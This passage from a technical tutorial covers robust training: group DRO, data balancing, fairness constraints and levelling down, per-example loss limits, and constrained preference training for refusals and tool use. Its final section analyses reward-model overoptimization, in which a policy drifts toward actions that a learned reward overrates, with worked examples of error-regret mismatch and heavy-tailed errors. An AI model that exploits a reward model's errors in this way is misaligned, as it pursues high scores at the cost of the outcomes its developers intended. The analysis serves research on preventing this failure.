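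A penalty or early stopping lowered the small group's accuracy when used with ordinary training. Both force the network to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network got 35.7% of the worst group's training images right under ordinary training and 97.5% under group DRO.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test images. With group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of its training examples and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

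### Balanced data and a retrained last layer

A much simpler remedy is to discard examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as group DRO and took about a seventh of the time. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the three earlier datasets and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments.

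| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal groups by discarding | Equal groups by sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 80.5% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Ordinary training also did far better than in the earlier comparison, where its worst-group accuracy was 47.8% on CelebA and 63.7% on Waterbirds. Both teams chose their final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried more training settings. Careful tuning may therefore produce much of the gain that Sagawa and colleagues attributed to group DRO.

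Balancing by repeating examples is less reliable, since it amounts to reweighting them. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tried it on a new version of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell from 37.6% to 36.6%. For discarding examples, they report a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% but an average across the groups of 77.7%. The average cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

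Pan and colleagues mainly found that the groups do not need to be exactly equal. In their mathematical model, equal groups gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across groups, and a tenth of all the mixtures they tried reached at least 91.8%. They also calculated which group's share a developer should increase first. When they repeated examples to match the resulting mixture, worst-group accuracy rose to 54.1%. This could save money when examples from a small group, such as images of rare skin cancers, are expensive to collect.

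A developer can also train a network in the ordinary way, freeze all but the last layer, and train a new last layer on a small balanced set of new examples. This method, deep feature reweighting, needs group labels only for the small set. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies for it, from an earlier paper, of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, almost the same as group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%.

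Retraining a network's last layer helps mainly when the new data are better balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested some researchers' reports that it helps even when the new examples are as unbalanced as the old ones. They varied the balance in both stages, and the new layer noticeably improved worst-group accuracy only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Developers can still use the method to improve an existing network without collecting group labels for all its training data.

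*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that on small training sets of about 800 examples, group DRO generally corrected a biased network more than retraining its last layer did, but took longer. Group DRO had little effect when the network's losses were already close to zero, and it sometimes made results worse for the majority groups.

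### Groups that nobody has labelled

Developers often have no record of users' race, sex or accent. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti et al., 2020) describes a second model that is trained to give higher weights to the examples the classifier handles badly. This model receives the inputs and the correct labels but no protected attributes. Because it calculates each weight from these features, it cannot raise the weight of one mislabelled example without also raising the weights of similar ones. Lahoti and colleagues report a higher AUC for the worst-served groups. The method can help a group only if the data contain some information about who belongs to it.

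Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on data that repeats the examples the first one got wrong. In tests by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1% over four datasets, barely above the 73.5% of ordinary training. Even this result required some group labels, which the researchers used to choose the final model. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points. A developer who can collect only a few group labels should therefore start with the validation data.

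Even with labels for everyone, a developer has to decide which groups to use. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested group DRO and resampling on the same data, divided into groups in several ways. Some divisions helped, but others reduced worst-group accuracy below that of ordinary training.

### Limits on the gap between groups

Another approach keeps the average loss as the objective but limits how much it may differ between groups. For two groups, A and B, the developer minimises the average loss subject to

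|average loss in A − average loss in B| ≤ δ.

The gap is 1.40 for Model F and 0.45 for Model G, so a limit of 0.5 would rule out F. Other fairness constraints apply to decisions instead of losses. Demographic parity, for example, requires the same share of positive decisions in every group. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) warns that replacing exact equality with a small tolerance can change the solution in ways that are hard to predict.

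Training a neural network under such a limit is difficult. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) found no algorithm guaranteed to work for typical neural networks. They compared four algorithms on census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma. The task was to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, with a limit on the difference in loss between white and non-white people.

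The algorithm with the best compromise keeps raising a penalty while the gap in loss between groups is too large. On test data, it reduced the difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions from about 20 percentage points to 17, but the error rate rose from 20.9% to 22.3%. Another algorithm switches between lowering the average loss and lowering the gap. It kept to the limit best, but on test data its decisions were slightly less fair than those of ordinary training by all three of the researchers' measures. Reducing the gap in loss therefore does not guarantee fairer decisions.

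### Making everyone worse off

A smaller gap can also mean that one group now gets worse results, with no benefit to the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. Suppose the developer of the speech recogniser has a third option, Model H:

| | Loss for native speakers | Loss for non-native speakers | Gap | Worst group's loss |
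|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Model G | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Model H | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

H is perfectly equal, but both groups would be better off with G. Mittelstadt and colleagues object most strongly in areas such as medicine, where a less accurate test for the better-served group leaves more people with cancer undiagnosed. They attribute the problem to measuring fairness only as a difference between groups, which makes equality the only goal, regardless of people's actual results.

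The objection doesn't apply in the same way to minimising the worst group's loss, which favours G. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their objective to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a society by how well its worst-off group does. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) cites the argument that such a rule allows inequality only when it helps the worst-off group. It adds that levelling down can return if a developer calculates the result for the worst-off people in each group and then requires those results to be equal across groups.

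Ranking models by the worst group's loss can also produce ties. A model with a loss of 0.60 for everyone would tie with G, although native speakers would do much worse with it. The developer needs a second rule for such ties, such as choosing the model that is better for the other group. Ranking this way also doesn't limit how much the majority's loss can rise. A model with losses of 0.55 for the majority and 0.59 for the minority would rank above G, because it improves the minority's loss by 0.01, even though it raises the majority's by 0.40. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of criticism of Rawls also applies to their approach.

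Group DRO can also make everyone worse off in practice. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared each group's results under 13 methods with those under carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets. The group DRO models were worse for both groups on two datasets in validation and on five in testing, where the differences were mostly about a point or less. No method for reducing bias was best everywhere. By the researchers' count, only RandAugment improved both groups' results on all seven test sets. It trains on randomly altered copies of the images and was not designed for fairness.

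Tan and colleagues defined groups by one attribute, such as the background, instead of combining it with the label, so their figures are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues. They also found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but not on datasets about people, so good results on Waterbirds may be weak evidence that a method reduces bias against social groups.

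Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. A hospital might require a cancer test to find at least 90% of cases in each group. If the test finds 95% in one group and 80% in another, the hospital has to improve the second result and gains nothing by lowering the first. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that such standards must also account for capacity. A hospital could meet any target for finding cancer by sending everyone for further tests, but if it can test only a fixed number of people, a higher standard for one group may mean fewer tests for another.

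## A loss limit for every training example

A developer can set a minimum standard for single examples as well as for groups, by requiring the loss on every training example to stay below a fixed limit. Ramirez and colleagues call this Feasible Learning. It has no average to minimise. The task is to find parameters w for which

ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w)) ≤ ε for every example i,

where ε (epsilon) is the limit. Any model that meets all the limits is acceptable, and no acceptable model counts as better than another.

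Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a streaming service. The company may look at average watch time, but each user cares only about their own recommendations.

With cross-entropy, a limit ε on an example's loss sets a minimum for p, the probability of the correct label. If −ln p ≤ ε, then p is at least e^(−ε), so a limit of 0.51 requires a probability of at least e^(−0.51) = 0.60. No other class can then have more than 0.40, so the top answer is right. Any limit below ln 2 = 0.69 guarantees a right answer, however many classes there are.

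Henhouse model A breaks this limit because its loss on the tenth picture is 4.61. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 on every picture, which meets the limit exactly, apart from rounding. A model that gave the right answer 0.99 on all ten pictures would also meet it, but Feasible Learning does not rank that model above B. Minimising the maximum loss would favour the more confident model. Ordinary training keeps rewarding higher confidence in right answers, while Feasible Learning stops rewarding it once the limit is met. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that this might improve calibration, but they did not test it.

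### One adjustable weight per example

Lagrange multipliers turn these limits into something that ordinary training can handle. Each example gets a multiplier λᵢ, a weight that starts at 0 and can't become negative. The training algorithm chooses parameters that make the sum

λ₁(ℓ₁ − ε) + … + λₙ(ℓₙ − ε)

small, while an imaginary opponent chooses multipliers that make it large. If one loss is above the limit, the opponent can make the sum as large as it likes by raising that example's multiplier. If every loss is within the limit, no term can be positive, and the most the opponent can achieve is 0. The model therefore keeps the sum down only by meeting every limit.

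In practice, both sides move in small steps. For each batch of examples, the algorithm first changes the multipliers to

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ + s × (ℓᵢ − ε)),

where s is a step size. It then takes an ordinary training step in which each example's slope counts in proportion to its multiplier.

Suppose the limit is 0.51, s is 1 and there are two pictures, one easy and one hard. The model initially assigns the correct label a probability of 0.90 for the easy picture and 0.20 for the hard one.

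| | Probability | Loss | Loss minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, easy picture | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Step 1, hard picture | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Step 2, easy picture | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Step 2, hard picture | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 1.28 |

After the first update, only the hard picture has any weight, so the training step ignores the easy one. Suppose this step raises the hard picture's probability to 0.50 but lowers the easy picture's to 0.55. Both losses are now slightly above the limit, so the second update gives both pictures some weight. The hard picture's weight is more than 14 times the easy one's, although their losses are nearly equal, because its multiplier also reflects the earlier violation. If the hard picture's probability then rose to 0.70, its multiplier would fall only to 1.13, and training would keep lowering its loss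 even though it already met the limit.

The extra work is small. The algorithm stores one number per example and updates it from a loss that it has to calculate anyway.

### Allowing exceptions

Some limits are impossible to meet. If the data contain the same photograph twice, once labelled "fox" and once "no fox", the two labels cannot both have a probability of 0.60. A model that gives each label a probability of 0.50 has a loss of 0.69 on each copy, and with s = 1 both multipliers keep growing by 0.18 at every step. Eventually the two copies can outweigh all the other examples and make training unstable.

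Ramirez and colleagues therefore propose a relaxed version, which gives each example an allowance uᵢ, known as a slack variable. It minimises

(α/2) × (u₁² + … + uₙ²), subject to ℓᵢ ≤ ε + uᵢ for every i,

where α is a positive constant and no allowance can be negative. If a model can meet all the original limits, the best allowances are 0. In the multiplier update, the only change is that each step also subtracts s × λᵢ/α. With α = 1, the multipliers of the two contradictory photographs stop growing at 0.18.

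For any given model, the cheapest allowance is exactly the amount by which the loss exceeds the limit. The relaxed problem is therefore the same as minimising

(α/2) × the sum of max(ℓᵢ − ε, 0)² over all examples.

This formula is again a sum over examples, so a violation on one example can offset violations on others. Squaring gives large violations more weight, so exceeding the limit by 2 on one example adds as much to the sum as exceeding it by 1 on four. The formula resembles the objective that Hashimoto and colleagues use to protect unknown groups, except that the developer sets the threshold.

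α multiplies the whole sum, so in theory it doesn't affect which model is best, but in real training it makes a large difference.

### Results on photographs

Ramirez and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with a loss limit for each image. The table shows averages over five runs. "Strict" means the method allowed no exceptions.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Mean test loss | Largest training loss | Largest test loss |
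|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 0.30 | 2.37 | 12.83 |
| Limit 0.51, strict | 91.8% | 0.34 | 4.99 | 14.87 |
| Limit 0.51, relaxed, α = 0.001 | 92.5% | 0.65 | 2.01 | 5.29 |
| Limit 0, relaxed, α = 0.001 | 92.8% | 0.31 | 2.70 | 7.17 |

The strict method did not keep every training loss within the limit. Its largest loss was about ten times the limit and twice the largest loss in ordinary training. It also got about 150 training images wrong, although meeting the limit requires getting every image right. Ordinary training came closer to a perfect fit, but its training accuracy of 100% is rounded. Its largest loss of 2.37 corresponds to a probability of 0.09 for the correct label, so it still got at least one image wrong in some runs.

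The relaxed method with a small α reduced the largest test losses. A limit of 0.51 also doubled the mean loss, partly because the network became less confident. Its mean training loss of 0.48 corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.62 for the correct label. With a limit of 0, the mean test loss barely rose, and the largest still fell from 12.83 to 7.17. Temperature scaling might work equally well. Dividing the ordinary network's scores by 1.8 would lower its largest test loss to roughly 7 without changing any answers, but Ramirez and colleagues did not make this comparison.

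They say that the tail of the losses shrank in all their tasks. But in their CIFAR-10 curves, ordinary training has a slightly smaller tail than both the strict method and the relaxed one with α = 1, on both training and test images.

The limit for the age photographs was deliberately set to 0, which no model could meet because some photographs appeared more than once with different ages. On test photographs, the strict method had a mean squared error of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for ordinary training. Its largest squared error was 12.39, compared with 11.11, which correspond to age errors of about 3.5 and 3.3 standard deviations. Another set of results for the same comparison gives maxima of 11.36 and 10.34. The strict method was worse both times, but the maximum for ordinary training also differed by about 0.8 between the two sets, so small differences in these maxima mean little.

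With a less extreme limit of 0.02, the strict method had a mean test error of 0.40, lower than that of ordinary training, but its largest error rose to 15.08. The relaxed method with α = 1 did better on both measures, with a mean error of 0.39 and a largest error of 9.67.

### Preferred and rejected replies

The language-model experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its original version, called the reference model. Let r⁺ be the preferred reply's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and r⁻ the same ratio for the rejected reply. The loss on one pair is

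−ln σ(β × (ln r⁺ − ln r⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and β is a constant, here 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. If training makes the preferred reply 148 times as probable and the rejected one 148 times less probable, the difference between the logarithms is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. A loss above 0.69 means that training has moved the model towards the rejected reply.

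Ramirez and colleagues applied the relaxed method to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Zephyr (3 billion). ChatGPT's scores determined which reply in each pair counted as preferred.

| Model | Training method | Mean test loss | Largest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Ordinary | 0.395 | 3.40 |
| Llama 3.1 | Relaxed limits | 0.424 | 2.69 |
| Zephyr | Ordinary | 0.402 | 7.42 |
| Zephyr | Relaxed limits | 0.457 | 5.35 |

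For both models, the tail of high losses shrank on new data, but the mean loss rose somewhat. All four largest losses are still far above 0.69, so even the models with limits moved the wrong way on some pairs. The comparison covers only losses, so it does not show whether users would prefer the resulting replies.

### Limits together with an average

Feasible Learning gives no reason to choose one acceptable model over another. To choose among them, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) bring back the average in *Every Sample Counts*, minimising the average of one loss while limiting a different quantity on every example. They tested this on three tasks with small language models.

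| Task | What the average measures | Requirement for every example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | Distance from a helpful model's replies | A refusal is probable if the request is unsafe and improbable if it is safe |
| Using software tools | Distance from a model trained to call tools | The right behaviour is probable and each of three wrong ones is improbable |
| Ranking search results | How highly the model ranks long passages | The relevant passage scores higher than each irrelevant one by a set margin |

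In the second task, a model's response can be a direct answer, a tool call, a request to the user for missing information or a statement that the necessary tool is unavailable.

Earlier methods usually limit only the average violation. Suppose a model refuses nine unsafe requests with a probability of 0.99 and a tenth with a probability of 0.10. Its average is 0.901, which would satisfy an average requirement of 0.90 even though the tenth request falls far below it. An average limit has a single multiplier, so it gives every example the same weight. With a limit for each example, each has its own multiplier, which can grow where the model is failing.

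Hounie and colleagues also add a learned relaxation. As in Feasible Learning, each example has an allowance u, with a penalty of β × u² (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). But here a larger allowance can also lower the average loss. Each allowance grows until the further improvement no longer outweighs the added penalty, so the examples whose limits interfere most with the main task get the largest exceptions. Raising β makes exceptions rarer and smaller. The idea goes back to soft-margin support vector machines, classifiers whose training adds a penalty for each example on the wrong side of a margin.

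The next table shows the CVaR of the violations over the worst 5% of test examples.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Using software tools | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

The large violations shrank in all three tasks on data the models had not seen. In the ranking task, neither a stricter average limit nor a heavier fixed penalty had the same effect. This difference is partly due to scale, because those two methods produced scores that were much further apart. Wider spacing alone doesn't change the order of the passages, which depends only on which scores are higher.

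Mean reciprocal rank is a better measure for users. It scores each search 1 if the highest-ranked relevant passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second place and so on, then averages the scores. The model trained with per-example limits scored 0.743, compared with 0.740 for a model trained only for relevance, and its top three passages were shorter, averaging 67 tokens instead of 74. Training with average limits never produced a score above 0.638.

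Hounie and colleagues say that per-example limits also gave a better average objective than average limits did in all three tasks. Their figures support this for refusals and ranking. For tools, however, the averages were 7.5 and 7 (lower is better), and the difference is within the margin of error.

The refusal experiments also measured how the models behaved. A language-model judge compared the new model's replies to ordinary requests with the original model's replies. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the new model's reply, adjusted for length.

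| Training method | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless replies on a second dataset | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average limit, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average limit, strict | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Limit on each example | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed limits, β = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |

Per-example limits preserved about four more points of the win rate than the strict average limit, with almost equal safety. The case for the relaxed per-example limits is less clear. The model trained with them refused slightly more requests and was more helpful than the one trained with the medium average limit, but it gave many more harmful replies on the second dataset. That dataset is the better test of safety, because the refusal measure counted any reply that began with a set phrase such as "I'm sorry".

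In the tool task, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters performed more evenly across situations when trained with per-example limits than with average limits. Its F1 score was 77 for asking a follow-up question and 79 for saying that a tool was unavailable, compared with 60 and 87 with average limits. Training with a preference loss called CPO gave a higher mean across the categories than per-example limits did (80.1 compared with 78.5), but a score of only 73 for follow-up questions. A developer who looked at the mean would choose CPO, but a user whose requests often lack information would be better off with the model trained with per-example limits.

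### Limits or fixed penalties

Developers usually handle extra requirements by adding a penalty with a fixed weight to the loss. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (*Position*, 2025) argue that this is often the wrong default when a requirement must be met, because there may be no weight that gives the right answer.

In their example, the developer picks a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x, and sin x must not exceed 0.5. The best choice is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is 0.87. A fixed penalty replaces this problem with minimising

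cos x + c × sin x.

This curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the lowest point is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, it is at x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. No value of the weight c puts the lowest point at π/6. Fixed group weights can fail for the same reason.

The best Lagrange multiplier for this problem would also fail if the developer used it as a fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues solve the problem with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines the multiplier with a squared penalty that changes the shape of the curve. Hounie and colleagues use the same technique, which gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.743 in their ranking task, compared with at most 0.711 for ordinary multipliers.

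Choosing fixed weights also takes work. *Position* describes an experiment that aimed for a network with at least half its parameters equal to 0. Finding a suitable penalty took five full training runs, while a constrained method needed one. In two timing tests, multipliers made a run 5.2% and 1.6% longer. In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues similarly complain that language model developers find the weights of different rewards by trial and error and then check the result against minimum requirements. The paper proposes training with those requirements as constraints.

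*Position* does not recommend limits for everything. A penalty suits a mild preference with no natural threshold and is simpler to program. A developer may reasonably prefer a penalty if moderate tuning gives an acceptable result.

Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach with Applications in Image Processing*, penalise each example only for the amount by which its loss exceeds its limit, and raise the weight of this penalty after every pass through the data. They prove that under certain conditions a version of this method with squared penalties approaches a solution that meets the limits. But their experiments use unsquared penalties, because squared ones tended to leave tiny violations on many examples.

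In one experiment, a network had to recognise handwritten digits, compress each image into 20 numbers, and rebuild the image from those numbers with an error of at most 0.01. The growing penalties in the table start at 100 and grow by the given factor after each of 250 passes.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Limits met in training | Limits met in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 97.1% | 68.5% | 68.6% |
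| Fixed at 1,000 | 95.5% | 85.2% | 82.5% |
| Growing by 1.005 | 97.0% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
| Growing by 1.01 | 96.5% | 77.7% | 73.8% |
| Growing by 1.02 | 95.3% | 84.2% | 74.6% |

Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that the growing penalty is easier to tune, since a tenfold change in the fixed weight has drastic effects. But on test images, the fixed penalty of 1,000 gave higher accuracy than the fastest-growing one and kept more images within the limit. This is probably because the growing penalty does nothing to reduce an image's error once it is below 0.01. Many training images then end up just inside the limit, and a similar new image with a slightly larger error will exceed it. A developer who wants new images to meet a limit of 0.01 may have to train with a stricter one.

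Lanzillotta and colleagues got better results in a medical application. They trained networks to hide a 200-bit message in chest X-rays, for example to record where an image came from, and limited the distortion of each image. They then ran a disease classifier on the marked X-rays. With an existing method that used a fixed penalty, the classifier's AUC for emphysema fell from 0.91 to 0.71. With a limit of 40 decibels, which allows a mean squared change of one ten-thousandth of the squared maximum pixel value, the AUC fell by no more than 0.002 for any disease, but the network recovered more of the message's bits incorrectly. They tried only one setting of the fixed penalty, so a heavier one might also have protected the images.

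### What the limits guarantee for new examples

The limits apply only to training examples, but users give the model new inputs. Lanzillotta and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for new data, and *Position* warns that a model can appear to meet a requirement during development and still violate it in use.

With the loss limit of 0.51 used on CIFAR-10, every wrong answer is a violation. The strict network was wrong on 0.3% of the training images and 8.2% of the test images, so at least 8.2% of the test images exceeded the limit. A network trained the ordinary way, without limits, got only 6.8% of the test images wrong.

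Hounie and colleagues also report two experiments in which per-example loss limits had little or no effect on test results. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one safety dataset, the limits changed the losses on training examples but left those on test examples almost the same. On a set of preference pairs, the limits raised the share of training pairs the model ranked correctly by five percentage points compared with another method, but made no difference on test pairs.

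A developer can still measure how often new examples break the limit. If 1,000 fresh examples from the same source as future inputs all meet it, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of future inputs will break it, because if the rate were 0.3%, only 5% of such tests would have no violations (0.997^1000 = 0.05). This result is an average over future inputs and doesn't guarantee that each one will meet the limit.

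### Choosing the limit

A limit is often easier to interpret than a penalty weight. A radiologist can look at marked X-rays and say how much distortion is acceptable, but cannot judge whether a penalty weight should be 100 or 1,000. A limit on training loss is less intuitive. Ramirez and colleagues chose 0.51 because it requires right answers with a small margin, then concluded from the results that it was probably too loose. Their relaxed method also needs a value for α, which they say may take extensive tuning. With the limit at 0.51, changing α from 1 to 0.001 lowered the largest test loss on CIFAR-10 from 13.72 to 5.29. Hounie and colleagues chose their limits for the tool task by validation accuracy, so using limits can still involve trial and error.

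No limit works well when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose ten patients have identical X-rays and one of them has pneumonia. A model that reports the true risk of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on the ill patient and 0.11 on each of the others. No model can meet a limit of 0.51 for all ten patients, because the lowest limit that can be met for all of them is 0.69, with a reported risk of 50%. The relaxed method with a limit of 0.51 would report about 43%. The top answer would still be "healthy", but a doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 13% would treat all ten patients, because the reported risk is more than four times the true risk.

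A wrong label has the same effect here as with the maximum loss if the model must treat similar examples alike. A large network can instead memorise the wrong label and meet the limit, but then the problem no longer shows up in the training losses.

In the age experiment, Ramirez and colleagues looked at photographs that had low losses but very large multipliers at the end of training. These included a blurred picture, an unusually old person and a person who appeared more than once with different ages. A developer could use such a list to find labels that need checking, but could not tell from a large multiplier, or from a high loss, whether a label is wrong or the example is just rare. Hounie and colleagues dealt with part of this problem before training by keeping only the safety examples that more than two people had labelled and on which all of them agreed.

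## Reward models with low average error that still lead to bad behaviour

A reward model scores the outputs of another AI system, which developers train to produce outputs with high scores. This training can lead the system straight to the reward model's errors, including errors too rare to affect its average loss. In the earlier cases, by contrast, the photographs and questions the model received didn't depend on how well it handled them.

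### From human comparisons to a score

People find it hard to put a number on a reply but can usually say which of two they prefer. Developers therefore show people pairs of replies to the same prompt and train a reward model to predict their choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built theirs from GPT-3 language models with an added output that gives a single number. The usual formula for turning scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry model:

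P(people prefer reply i to reply j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores. If the scores are 2 and 1, people should prefer the first reply with a probability of 0.73. Training minimises the mean cross-entropy of these predictions. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if people did prefer the first reply and 1.31 if they preferred the second.

The developer then uses the scores to improve a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model and an action is a whole reply. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

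### A mean error of 0.0011 and a regret of 10

Suppose an assistant can take only two actions:

| Action | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 99.99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.01% | −9 | 2 | 11 |

The mean error on the data is only 0.9999 × 0 + 0.0001 × 11 = 0.0011. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always picks b. It gets a true reward of −9, while the best policy gets 1, so its regret, the difference between the two, is 10. On the actions this policy takes, the mean error is 11, ten thousand times as high as on the data.

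Training on the largest losses, or limiting the loss on every example, could correct the score for b only if b is in the training data. In 10,000 random examples, b appears once on average and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. A reward model has one if its expected error on the data distribution is low but a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has high regret. If r is the true reward, r̂ the learned one and π̂ a policy that maximises r̂, this means

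average of |r̂ − r| over the data ≤ ε, but regret of π̂ ≥ L,

for a small ε and a large L. Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough error does guarantee low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions still allow a mismatch.

The two-action example is enough to see why. The policy picks b only if b's learned reward is at least as high as a's, so the regret cannot exceed the error on a plus the error on b. If every action makes up at least a share p of the data, these two errors together add at least p times their sum to the mean error. Therefore

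regret ≤ ε/p.

In the example, the limit on regret is 0.0011/0.0001 = 11, just above the actual regret of 10. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the developer would need a mean error of 0.0001. But however small the error limit ε is, the scores in the table meet it if b makes up less than ε/11 of the data, and the regret is still 10. A language model can produce so many different replies that p is practically 0, which makes the guarantee useless.

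Comparisons can also leave the reward undetermined. Suppose nobody has compared b with anything, so the data fit a true reward for b of either −9 or 2. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes making the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards that fit the data. Picking a loses 1 if b is worth 2, while picking b loses 10 if b is worth −9, so this rule picks a. The rule can protect against an action missing from the data because its worst case covers possible rewards instead of training examples, but it would also avoid a new action that really was better. So far, the paper's algorithm handles only the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another.

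### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers commonly start from a reference policy π₀, such as the language model before reinforcement learning, and penalise the new policy π for moving away from it. They maximise

average learned reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(r̂/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference policy picks b 0.01% of the time, the results are:

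| β | Probability of b | KL divergence | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 1.015 | 0.854 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 5.7 | 1.69 | −5.9 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 9.2 | 2.00 | −9.0 |

A strong penalty keeps b rare, but halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes b the usual choice. The learned reward rises with each row of the table, so it can't be used to detect this change.

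When rewards are bounded, a small KL divergence from the reference policy limits how much the mean true reward can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most the range of the rewards times √(KL/2). With a range of 10 and a divergence of 0.02, the policy can be at most 1 better or worse than the reference. At a divergence of 2, the limit equals the whole range, so it rules nothing out. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments reached divergences of about 10.

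If a reward model's errors have no upper limit, keeping the new policy very close to the reference policy may not prevent bad behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the reference policy produces an error above t with a probability of 1/t². A new policy could produce errors above one million with a probability of 1 in 100,000. This would raise the mean learned reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.00015, and the replies need not be any better.

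Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. The errors in the two-action example are light-tailed, since none exceeds 11. They still cause harm because the large overestimate falls on the bad action, so the errors are not independent of the true reward.

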